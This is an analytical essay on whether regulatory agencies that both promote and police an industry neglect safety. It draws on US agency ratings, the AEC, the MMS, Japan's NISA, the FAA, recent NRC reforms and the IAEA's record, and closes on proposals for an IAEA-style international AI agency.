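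Growth is much easier to see than an accident that did not happen. Suppose the director of a nuclear agency can assign twenty engineers to either licensing or inspections. Licensing work would raise the number of licences issued each year from six to twelve, while inspections would cut the annual chance of a severe accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If an accident would cost $200 billion, the inspections are worth $100 million a year. Yet the chance of going ten years without an accident is 99.0% without the inspections and 99.5% with them. A minister looking back over the decade can count the licences but has almost no way of telling whether the director was careful.

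If this is how mixed mandates cause harm, safety should suffer while the agency's other work does well.

### Carrigan's comparison of US agencies

Carrigan, whose formal model of combined agencies assumed faithful staff, also tested how such agencies perform in practice. He used ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and scored each agency using only the part of the grade that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals, giving larger programmes more weight. He classed an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

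| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Mean score out of 100 | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 40.0 and 93.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 8.3 and 91.1 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 2.5 and 86.8 |

Mixed agencies scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest after Carrigan controlled for funding and for either an agency's political leaning or its parent department. The gap is nearly half the standard deviation across all agencies and was statistically significant with both sets of controls. The best mixed agencies still did better than most of the others.

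Agencies that only regulate had the highest mean score, so the difficulty of scoring well on regulation is a poor explanation for the lower scores of agencies that combine it with other work. Nor does combining programmes seem to lower scores in general. Carrigan checked six other kinds of programme, including research and competitive grants, and found that agencies combining them with different work scored significantly lower for only one kind, services that federal employees provide directly.

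Within mixed agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and other programmes 48.2, so regulation did not lose out to the other work, contrary to the multitask argument. Both kinds of programme did badly, and goal ambiguity may be part of the reason. In mixed agencies, 29.1% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 31.9% in purely regulatory agencies and 32.3% in non-regulatory ones. Carrigan found that this difference accounted for only some of the gap in performance.

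The equal scores are only partial evidence that mixed agencies do not neglect safety. A programme could meet its target for completed inspections even if its inspectors overlooked a corroded pipe, and the budget office would probably have rated it a success. The ratings may be weakest at measuring the kind of safety work that the theory expects officials to neglect.

The ratings have other weaknesses. The government was grading itself, and agencies helped set their own scores. More conservative agencies also tended to score higher. A difference in political leaning about as large as that between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior went with an 11-point rise, more than the gap for mixed agencies. Carrigan controlled for political leaning using a survey of experts, but that measure is rough. There were only eleven pure regulators, so one or two unusual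 agencies could change their average a good deal. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book adds that the ratings do not show whether an agency's goals were worth achieving, so a heavy-handed regulator might score well by efficiently destroying an industry.

Governments do not assign mandates at random. They may give extra jobs to agencies that already work in difficult fields, in which case the difficulty of the field, rather than the mixed mandate, would explain some of the low scores. But they may also break up the mixed agencies that perform worst, which would make the remaining ones look better than mixed agencies are in general.

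The most serious limitation for the dispute about promotion is that "other work" covers almost anything. An agency that inspects mines and funds research on earthquakes would count as mixed, though it has no reason to go easy on mine owners. Carrigan addressed this in a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018). He found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helped explain the poorer results.

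An agency that helps companies build reactors and also decides whether those reactors are safe is in this position. This makes the 2018 finding the best statistical evidence against mixed mandates, even though it comes from US agencies of many kinds. Carrigan still finds combining the jobs better in some cases, so the evidence doesn't show that governments should always split such agencies. He also warns that ranking conflicting jobs within an agency can lead staff to neglect one.

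### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC's regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to inhibit the industry's growth, according to *Our History*, a page published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulatory work. In 1955 one AEC commissioner worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it could get established.

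Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor planned for a site near Detroit, shows what could go wrong. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the AEC's chairman told Congress in 1956 that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking. His staff had not finished the review needed to authorise construction. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, had found too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely. The AEC granted the permit anyway. After the reactor reached full power, a problem with its sodium coolant melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

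Fermi 1 caused little damage, so the case is weak evidence that the AEC endangered the public, but it is good evidence about how the agency made decisions. A chairman who has promised to celebrate a new plant will find it awkward to refuse its permit.

The AEC's licensing slowed even though the agency also promoted nuclear power. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in the 1960s while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Supporters of nuclear power complained about the delays and critics about safety. In 1974 Congress gave promotion to a new energy research agency and safety to the NRC.

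After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter reported that some of the AEC's old "promotional philosophy" had survived the split in key NRC offices below the top. The NRC then began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant, and it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The accident seems to have changed the regulators' behaviour more than the split did. Still, an agency that also had to promote nuclear power to the public might have found it harder to become so strict.

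Outsiders also kept pressing the NRC to go easier on the industry. At a Senate hearing in 1998, according to Longstreth and colleagues, the head of the industry's trade body complained of nearly twenty years of failed reform, and Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted a more risk-focused approach. Both the companies and a former nuclear safety director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, praised the resulting system. So political pressure can sometimes improve a regulator, but a budget threat of this size can push officials towards leniency whatever their mandate.

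### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the money. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that he would divide the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 separate bodies were handling revenue, leasing and safety.

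Salazar's explanation is plausible for leasing, because the agency's offshore programme both sold companies the right to drill and restrained them once they had it. Carrigan later found this kind of conflict the most harmful. The explanation is less convincing for revenue, because the tax collectors in Colorado already had too little contact with the offshore staff. The agency's functions were therefore more separate than the criticism implied.

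Some of the misconduct at the agency did not depend on its mixed mandate. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they inspected. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. A safety-only agency with the same inspectors in the same oil towns could easily have had the same problem.

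Congress had also wanted more drilling. The Cato Institute review describes how Congress almost abolished the agency a little over a decade after its creation in 1982, then passed a law in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling. Growing lease revenue helped secure the agency's future, and politicians of both parties generally praised it until the spill. Its officials could see what the people who controlled their budget valued, and reorganising the agency would not have changed those priorities.

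### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. NISA's own mandate was safety, so the mixed mandate was the ministry's. NISA officials could expect to move between regulatory jobs and other posts in the ministry, so an inspector who antagonized the nuclear industry might have caused problems for his next boss.

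After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. Its report of July 2012 called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner. The commission found that the company and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity, but NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, did not make the company act.

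The commission also described an episode from the early 1990s, before NISA existed. Another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, and it asked the operators to write the justification for not doing so. The officials relied on the operators, who had the engineers and the data. Because the Nuclear Safety Commission was separate from the ministry and had no job of promoting nuclear power, this episode fits Stigler's account of capture better than it fits a theory about mixed mandates.

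Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The law that created it restricts transfers of its staff back to ministries that promote nuclear power. This gives inspectors less reason to please a future boss there, and it may matter more than which ministry the regulator belongs to. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor at Tsuruga.

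NISA probably would not have made the same decision. But by 2024, the Fukushima accident would have made even an unreformed regulator warier. The Kurokawa commission warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

### The Federal Aviation Administration after 1996

Congress tried a smaller change with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which for decades had a duty to promote aviation as well as to make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too friendly to a fast-growing airline. That October Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's main duties and made safety its highest priority. The lawmakers who negotiated the bill said they wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's two jobs conflicted and did not intend to change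 how the agency worked.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee, which published its investigation in September 2020, found that the FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did such work reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

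After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the model might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA nevertheless kept it in service while Boeing worked on a fix.

An agency can evidently remain too close to the industry it regulates for more than twenty years after losing its promotional duty. Part of the reason was a shortage of experts. Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and checking everything independently would have required many more staff than Congress funded. Splitting a mixed agency does not fix this shortage, and could worsen it if the promotional side keeps the best engineers.

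The 1996 change may still have helped. Flying became much safer over the next two decades, though for many reasons, and nobody knows how safe it would have become if the FAA had still had to promote aviation.

Histories like these are also a biased sample, because reporters and legislators examine an agency's mandate after a disaster and seldom study a mixed agency where nothing went wrong. Severe accidents are so rare that most agencies will look safer in the ten years after a reorganisation than in the year that prompted it, even if the reorganisation achieved nothing.

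### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2024

Fifty years after Congress took promotion away from the nuclear regulators, it told them to pay attention to nuclear power's benefits again. The ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The law kept the NRC's existing duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of the public.

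In January 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a new mission statement, which describes it as protecting public health and safety by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technologies. The old statement, reproduced in World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, mentioned regulation and protection but not deployment.

President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), a report to Congress, quotes the order as requiring that the NRC's mission include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The NRC must also consider what more nuclear power would do for economic and national security. The order presents this as what Congress had directed, but Congress used weaker words. A regulator told not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily has no duty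 to facilitate it. The NRC still does not fund or sell reactors, so it is not a second AEC, but it is probably closer to having a mixed mandate than at any time since 1974.

The order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to revise its regulations. The agency proposed eight rules in July and August 2026, which nearly completed the set of proposals, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In late October it finished a rule that *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies can now support a licence application with safety evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised. Under the order, the NRC should focus on new risks and not revisit those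 already addressed by these departments, one of which, Energy, also promotes nuclear power.

A second rule followed on 30 October, setting schedules for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. It aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start before the staff finish their technical review. On 12 November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts about Fermi 1 the AEC had overridden. The committee will concentrate on novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

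The most disputed proposal concerns the requirement that plants keep radiation exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop this requirement but keep the limits, and it expected to finish the rule within months (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). A plant would then have less reason to install a cheap shield that would halve a worker's dose if the dose was already legal. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity". Plants would still have to take stronger precautions as doses approached the limit.

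Congress may add more changes. In September 2026, a House committee unanimously approved six bills on matters including hearings, staffing and independent technical review (Finan, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). Two months earlier, though, Democrats had objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

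Supporters of these reforms also claim that efficiency and safety can reinforce each other. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Making Nuclear Regulatory Reform Durable* argues that this can happen when reforms direct regulators' effort to where it matters most. The advisory committee is an example. Longstreth and colleagues report that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that supports advanced reactors, concluded from interviews that the committee's reviews of familiar reactor types were slow and generally not useful, while its reviews of new designs were valuable. If the committee spends less time on familiar types, it may well catch more real problems, and it would presumably still examine a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1.

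However, this is an argument for efficient regulation, and a regulator can work efficiently without a duty to help the industry grow. The argument does not justify counting a new reactor's economic benefits when deciding whether the reactor is safe enough.

The reforms also make speed much more visible. The order requires deadlines, with caps on the fees the NRC can charge, and every notice of a contested hearing will now include a target completion date. The NRC is also introducing performance indicators to track timeliness, among other things. Accidents avoided can't be measured as simply. The agency tells staff in its guidance that safety and security are the starting point for every decision, but an engineer three weeks behind schedule may pay more attention to the deadline.

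External pressure has grown too. In 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, and the Center on Global Energy Policy mentions reports of apparent political pressure on the agency's decisions and staff. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), urged the NRC to use exemptions and interim policies so that companies could benefit before the new rules were final. In June 2026 Nieh defended the agency's autonomy with the words "Independence does not mean isolation", which Acharya (2026) uses as a title, and argued that rising demand for power requires regulators to act faster.

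The accident record will take many years to show whether any of this affects safety. The NRC's decisions could give earlier signs, such as whether it still refuses weak applications and what it does when the advisory committee has doubts about a design the White House wants.

### What carries over to international agencies

The multitask problem carries over most easily to international agencies, because it does not depend on enforcement power. The IAEA can count the countries its technical cooperation reaches but not the accidents its reviewers prevented. A Director General seeking another term, or a government that wants to show what its contribution bought, will find technical cooperation much more useful to cite than accident prevention.

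Staff attitudes probably persist in international agencies too. In the United States, the AEC's outlook survived in an agency with a new name and a new law. The IAEA's separate departments for nuclear energy and nuclear safety may therefore protect safety judgements less than they appear to, especially if staff expect to move between them. The IAEA could copy Japan's restrictions on transfers, but this would make it somewhat harder to pool its experts.

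Carrigan's 9.5 points do not apply directly to the IAEA. His ratings cover agencies under one government, and the conflict he considers most harmful arises when an agency must restrain someone it also supports. The IAEA faces a similar conflict because it helps governments plan reactors and later reviews those governments' regulators, but the conflict is probably milder because the reviews are voluntary.

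Evidence from national regulators cannot test the argument that assistance attracts members. A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States must deal with the NRC whether or not the NRC is helpful. Congress could therefore remove promotion from the regulator's job without losing anyone to regulate. If an international agency gave up promotion, some states might leave or ignore it. The AEC and NISA are good evidence that promotion can damage safety judgements, but they do not show how much safety work an international agency could still do without promotion.

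Mistakes in the design of an international agency are also harder to correct than mistakes in the design of a national regulator. Japan set up a new regulator eighteen months after Fukushima. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. Members approved an amendment in 1999 to enlarge the Board of Governors, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

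## The IAEA's own record

If promotion makes an international agency lenient about safety, there should be signs of it in the IAEA's work since 1957. Two writers who knew the agency well concluded that promotion had not made it lenient. Their judgement deserves weight, but neither offered much evidence about particular safety decisions.

### The case for the defence

Fischer wrote in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the agency's staff "have not tempered their approach to safety or safeguards" to protect the nuclear industry or keep nuclear power cheap. He called the choice between promotion and regulation a "false dichotomy". Most of what people described as promotion was help in fields such as medicine and farming, and nuclear power took less than 2.6% of the agency's regular spending in 1996. When developing countries asked about reactors, he said, the agency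 usually told them to compare their options, train staff and prepare their laws, but to wait before investing. In his view, the agency's staff would have been much stricter if governments had let them.

Fischer helped negotiate the Statute, worked on the agency's external relations from 1957 to 1981 and later advised it. The agency published his book and paid part of its cost, though Hans Blix, then Director General, wrote in the preface that the opinions were Fischer's own. Few people knew the institution better, but his job was to deal with governments, so he may not have seen how safety teams decided what to put in their reports. His best example of the agency's toughness comes from safeguards, where North Korean officials complained that its inspectors behaved like police searching a suspect's house. He gave no comparable example of safety staff criticising a project that their colleagues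 were promoting.

The budget figure can also understate how much the agency promotes nuclear power. It shows that few of the agency's staff worked on nuclear power, but a Director General can do a lot of promotion with a speech, which costs almost nothing.

Findlay, a former Australian diplomat who became an academic, spent two and a half years on his 2012 study and interviewed officials and diplomats, most of whom he did not name. He concluded that the agency had "judiciously balanced" its roles. He criticised it freely on other matters, including its management of technical cooperation, which makes his favourable conclusion more credible. But on the conflict of interest he relied largely on Fischer's statement about the staff, which he quoted, so his verdict is only partly independent of Fischer's.

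Findlay added his own argument that the mixed mandate restrains promotion, because an agency that must also warn governments about accidents and weapons cannot be as enthusiastic as the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. He thought the agency's long lists of requirements had put some governments off nuclear power altogether, and that the agency had probably dampened the industry's wilder expectations.

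If he was right, safety work made the agency's promotion more responsible. That would support half of the reinforcement claim, but leave open whether promotion made the agency's safety work better or worse.

### Two bad forecasts

The agency's forecasts were not always so restrained. Its 1974 survey projected 140 plants, which was far too high, and two writers quoted by Findlay said there were "few more ridiculous documents in the history of nuclear overstatement". The survey is also hard to reconcile with Fischer's claim that the agency's advice was cautious from the start. Fischer could still be right if the agency's advisers were telling individual governments to wait while their colleagues in Vienna forecast an enormous market.

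ElBaradei was more careful than the agency's website, which put the number of countries interested in nuclear power at 60. In September 2009 he told an interviewer that about 50 countries had said they wanted nuclear power, but he asked how many would really develop a programme and said he had never used the term "nuclear renaissance". By 2012, after Fukushima, Findlay put the number of serious candidates at fewer than a dozen.

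An inflated forecast could affect safety indirectly, because a government that believes sixty others are about to order reactors may rush to order its own before its regulator is ready. But many governments and companies were also too optimistic in the 1970s, after the oil crisis made nuclear power look attractive, and most of them were not running safety reviews. The forecasts are decent evidence that the agency's staff shared the industry's hopes, but poor evidence that anyone passed an unsafe plant.

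### What the critics have shown

Critics of the agency often infer how it behaves from its founding purpose. Twelve days after the Fukushima accident began, Ozharovsky (2011) called the agency a lobbyist for the nuclear industry in *The IAEA does not deal with nuclear safety*, an article for the environmental group Bellona. He pointed out that it had never closed a reactor and argued that it had not warned about Fukushima because it was either incompetent or, more likely, not independent. The first point proves little, since the agency has no power to close reactors. The second is more serious, and we can check part of it against the agency's 2007 review of Japan.

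The agency's public response to the accident was poor. According to Findlay, it said nothing publicly for 24 hours and gave its first press briefing after four days, relying entirely on information from the Japanese government. An exasperated US ambassador told its officials that people wanted to know whether they could safely eat a lettuce leaf from Fukushima. An agency that promotes nuclear power might well prefer to say little after an accident, but so might any intergovernmental body afraid of contradicting a member state. Findlay did not blame the agency's promotional role.

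More recent critics have focused on Grossi, the current Director General. In a 2024 CounterPunch article, *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*, Linda Pentz Gunter, head of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, argued that the agency was spreading the technology behind the dangers it warned about. Her main concern was weapons, but she also mentioned Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which is close to the fighting. Grossi had warned of a catastrophe there while insisting the problem was the war, not nuclear energy.

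Ramana and Wang, in *More nuclear reactors?* (2024), made a similar complaint in more detail. Grossi had urged the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank to pay for nuclear plants, and in March 2024 he went to Baghdad and committed the agency to helping Iraq build a reactor. Israel and the United States had bombed Iraq's reactors in the past, and Grossi called for "turning the page" on that history. Ramana and Wang thought he should have told the banks and governments he was courting that a reactor could become a target. They wanted the agency to give up promotion entirely.

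This criticism of Grossi's advice is fair, because anyone recommending a purchase should tell the buyer about the risks. But it concerns the agency's promotion, and it does not identify a safety review that the promotion weakened.

Greenpeace (2015), which opposes nuclear power, came closer to doing so. It accepted that the IAEA's report on Fukushima was right to criticise both the plant's owner and the old regulator. But it objected that the IAEA had described Japan's approach to earthquake design as conservative, with sufficient safety margins, when nobody had yet inspected much of the critical equipment inside the reactors. It also accused the agency of ignoring flaws in Japan's new earthquake rules. Engineers could confirm or reject these claims about safety judgements as more of the plant becomes accessible.

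### The 2007 review of Japan

In June 2007 an IAEA team reviewed NISA, the Japanese regulator whose failings became notorious after the Fukushima accident. The review is probably the best available test of the IAEA's safety work. NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the reviewers had to judge a mixed mandate, and they did so without hindsight, less than four years before the accident.

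An IAEA standard requires a regulator to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was formally attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the part of the economy ministry that set energy policy. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) nevertheless concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency and met the standard. It suggested only that Japanese law "could" reflect this more clearly in future.

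The team noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion, but cited no case of a minister doing so. It also compared NISA only with the energy agency, although the same minister was responsible for both and signed the reactor licences. The team did not separately assess whether NISA was independent of the minister, which was the harder question.

The reviewers knew that officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry. They treated this as a threat to NISA's expertise and suggested changing how often people moved, but they did not ask whether these moves might also make officials lenient.

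The IAEA's reviewers seem to have worried more that NISA was overbearing. They had the impression that it overruled companies instead of listening to them, and they encouraged it to build mutual understanding and trust. The Japanese Diet's Kurokawa commission later described an industry in which resisting regulators and covering up small accidents had become accepted practice. Both descriptions may be partly right, since a regulator can be strict about the thickness of a weld and still give way on a far more expensive sea wall.

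The team's treatment of severe accidents looks worst in retrospect. The team recorded that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, because the authorities considered preventive measures sufficient. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. Fukushima was an accident of this kind. The team had found a crucial gap but did not recommend closing it by law. It suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, and in these reviews a suggestion is weaker than a recommendation.

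The team was firmer on other matters. Japanese inspectors could use their full powers only at times fixed by law and otherwise depended in some cases on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company. The team recommended that they be able to inspect at any time, which it is unlikely to have proposed if it simply wanted to please the industry. It also recommended clarifying NISA's power to shut a plant for poor performance, and asked Japan to sort out the overlapping roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which supervised NISA.

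### What Japan did with the advice

After the accident, another IAEA team told Japan to guarantee its regulator's independence and define roles clearly. The 2007 team had also asked for clearer roles, but it had found NISA effectively independent. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) was therefore only half right in reporting that the agency had given the same advice in 2007. NISA's place in the ministry had not changed in the meantime, so the accident presumably led the agency to see the arrangement differently.

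Japan did not act on the recommendation about inspections either. When the agency reviewed the country's new regulator in January 2016, inspectors still lacked free access to plants. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said the 2007 mission had raised the problem but Japan had never taken action, according to Claims Journal (2016). Philippe Jamet, who led the 2016 team and had spoken at the closing meeting of the 2007 review as an IAEA director, said that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want".

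This time Japan acted on the advice. In April 2016, about a week after the government received the final report, the new regulator's commissioners decided to give inspectors more discretion and free access, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported. The IAEA had no more power over Japan than in 2007, but its advice now went to a regulator that had replaced a disgraced one and wanted to be seen as strict.

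A second visit might have put some pressure on NISA. Under IAEA guidelines, a follow-up mission should take place two to four years after the first, according to Japan's nuclear industry forum (JAIF 2020). NISA never had one, though Japan did have a follow-up four years after the 2016 review.

### Promotion, diplomacy or lack of power

The agency's lack of power helps explain why Japan could ignore the advice on inspections for nine years, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers found NISA independent, since they could have reported that it wasn't without having any power over Japan.

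Promotion might explain it, but the review shows little sign of the agency's promoters. The team consisted of ten outside experts from nine countries, described as senior regulators, along with two specialists from the agency's nuclear safety division and an assistant. Its leader was André-Claude Lacoste, the French regulator who played down the idea of an international watchdog in 2011. Nobody on the team worked for the IAEA's nuclear energy department. Any promotional influence must have been indirect, for example through a shared hope that a leading nuclear country would turn out to be well regulated, which is possible but would leave few traces in a report.

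Diplomacy seems a better explanation. Japan invited the team, chose the scope of the review and supplied a self-assessment as its starting point. The main visit lasted six days. The IAEA described the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit", and said the service accepted different ways of organising a regulator. The reviewers also had reason to be considerate, since their hosts might one day review their agencies in turn. The review called the regulator independent and then suggested that the law should show this more clearly, as people might if they had noticed a problem and wanted to avoid a row. The reviewers may also simply have believed what Japanese officials told them.

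Some evidence from outside the agency supports this explanation. Reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has no promotional purpose, involved the same governments and were just as polite, and they did not get Japan to separate NISA from the ministry either.

A comparison of the two IAEA reviews also suggests, though weakly, that the mandate does not explain the earlier praise. The 2007 team credited Japan with at least sixteen good practices and the 2016 team with two, although the agency was promoting nuclear power in both years. This is weak evidence because the review service may have become more sparing with praise everywhere, and the agency warns against comparing such numbers between countries. A promoter also has more reason to be strict when the public has just seen reactors explode.

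The 2007 review was probably mild mainly because of diplomacy. The IAEA's promotional role may have contributed, but the review gives no direct evidence that it did.

### Separate departments under one head

Findlay's main explanation for the balance he saw was the agency's internal structure. The departments for nuclear energy, nuclear safety and security, and safeguards each have their own head. A safety reviewer who finds that a country's inspectors are badly trained reports to a manager responsible for safety, who gains nothing if that country orders a reactor. Energy planners can't change the finding. Findlay suggested that this separation, despite its drawbacks, might have protected the agency's judgement.

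Promotion and safety are not fully separated even at the working level. The nuclear energy department also handles the technical side of managing waste and dismantling nuclear facilities, so some people do safety work alongside colleagues whose main job is to help nuclear power succeed.

The separation does not extend to the Director General, who is in charge of every department, presents the budget and speaks for the agency in public. Findlay observed that the mandate obliges each Director General to be enthusiastic about nuclear energy in any country that wants it, despite any private doubts.

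Iraq could become a test if the agency's reviewers conclude in a few years that its regulator isn't ready to oversee a reactor. Their report would embarrass a government that the Director General had promised to help. He might publish it without hesitation, and a careful review would arguably be part of that help. But the reviewers would have to choose their words with his promise in mind, which would put them in much the same position as the staff who reviewed Fermi 1.

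The agency could reduce this problem without splitting in two. It could let the head of safety publish findings without the Director General's approval, or have an outside panel choose the reviewers. Neither change would stop a Director General from influencing budgets and careers, which matter to staff at least as much as any single report.

### Does the 2012 verdict still hold?

Findlay's claim that the mandate restrains promotion now looks doubtful. In 2021 Grossi told an industry forum that the agency had perhaps been "a bit more subdued" in the past, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* (2021). He said that its staff were "not selling anything", but also that new reactor designs would lack "marketability" without safety standards. Since then he has campaigned for nuclear power at climate conferences, the 2024 summit and the UN. Many governments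 also want more nuclear power. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*, Findlay's later paper about the agency's safeguards workload, counts 31 states that had pledged by 2024 to triple nuclear energy by 2050. The Statute's objectives are the same as they were under the more cautious ElBaradei, so the restraint that Findlay saw probably owed more to ElBaradei himself and the mood of the time than to the mandate. Findlay's other claim, that promotion has not corrupted the agency's safety judgements, may still be true. Grossi's critics have not produced a safety review that the agency softened, and he has warned loudly about Zaporizhzhia. But those warnings do fairly little harm to his promotion of nuclear power, because he can blame the danger on the war. A harsh report on the regulator of a country new to nuclear power would be much better evidence that the agency's safety judgements are sound.

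### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful study would compare the IAEA's findings with those of reviewers from bodies that don't promote nuclear power. Both teams would need to examine the same regulator or plant at about the same time, on the same terms, and without seeing each other's conclusions. The comparison could help show why an IAEA review was mild, because each explanation predicts a different result.

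| Main cause of a mild or ineffective IAEA review | What a safety-only team invited on the same terms would probably do |
|---|---|
| Promotion | Criticise the host more harshly |
| Diplomacy | Be about as mild as the IAEA |
| Lack of power | Give similar advice, which the host would ignore just as often |

The Japanese parliament's inquiry is not a fair comparison. It had no mandate to promote nuclear power and was far harsher than the 2007 team, but it also investigated after a disaster, when everyone knew which weaknesses had mattered. A good study would use reviews from before anything went wrong. It would also give more weight to problems that are expensive to fix, such as inadequate flood defences, because a biased reviewer has little reason to hide minor ones, such as a missing signature.

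Researchers could also compare the IAEA's reviews of countries that its energy staff are helping to get reactors with its reviews of similar countries that they are not helping. If the first group received gentler reports despite having equally weak regulators, promotion would be the most obvious explanation. Similar countries would be hard to find, because a government that asks for help with a reactor may also have worked harder on its regulator.

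Drafts might reveal more than either comparison. In 2007 the reviewers gave NISA their draft notes on 30 June, and the IAEA issued the final report on 20 December. If the notes were blunter about NISA's independence than the final report, someone softened the finding between those dates. The correspondence would show whether the Japanese government, the reviewers or IAEA management asked for the change.

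## What proposed AI agencies would share, and on what conditions

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence copy the IAEA's bargain, in which governments accept rules about a technology's use in return for some of its benefits. They mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A few companies, largely in the United States and China, train these systems on huge numbers of advanced chips, which provide computing power, or compute. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model.

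In one way, AI suits the bargain better than nuclear power does. Only about 50 of the IAEA's members have an interest in nuclear energy, while almost every government has some use for AI in its hospitals, schools and offices. But a model's weights are much easier to pass on than a reactor, because an employee can copy them onto a drive and the company may never notice.

### An agency that could cost a country its chips

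Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency with an openly mixed mandate. He takes its objectives almost word for word from Article II of the IAEA's Statute, but replaces the ban on military use with a duty to ensure, as far as possible, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI unsafely or insecurely. Unlike the IAEA, the agency would therefore have safety among its stated objectives.

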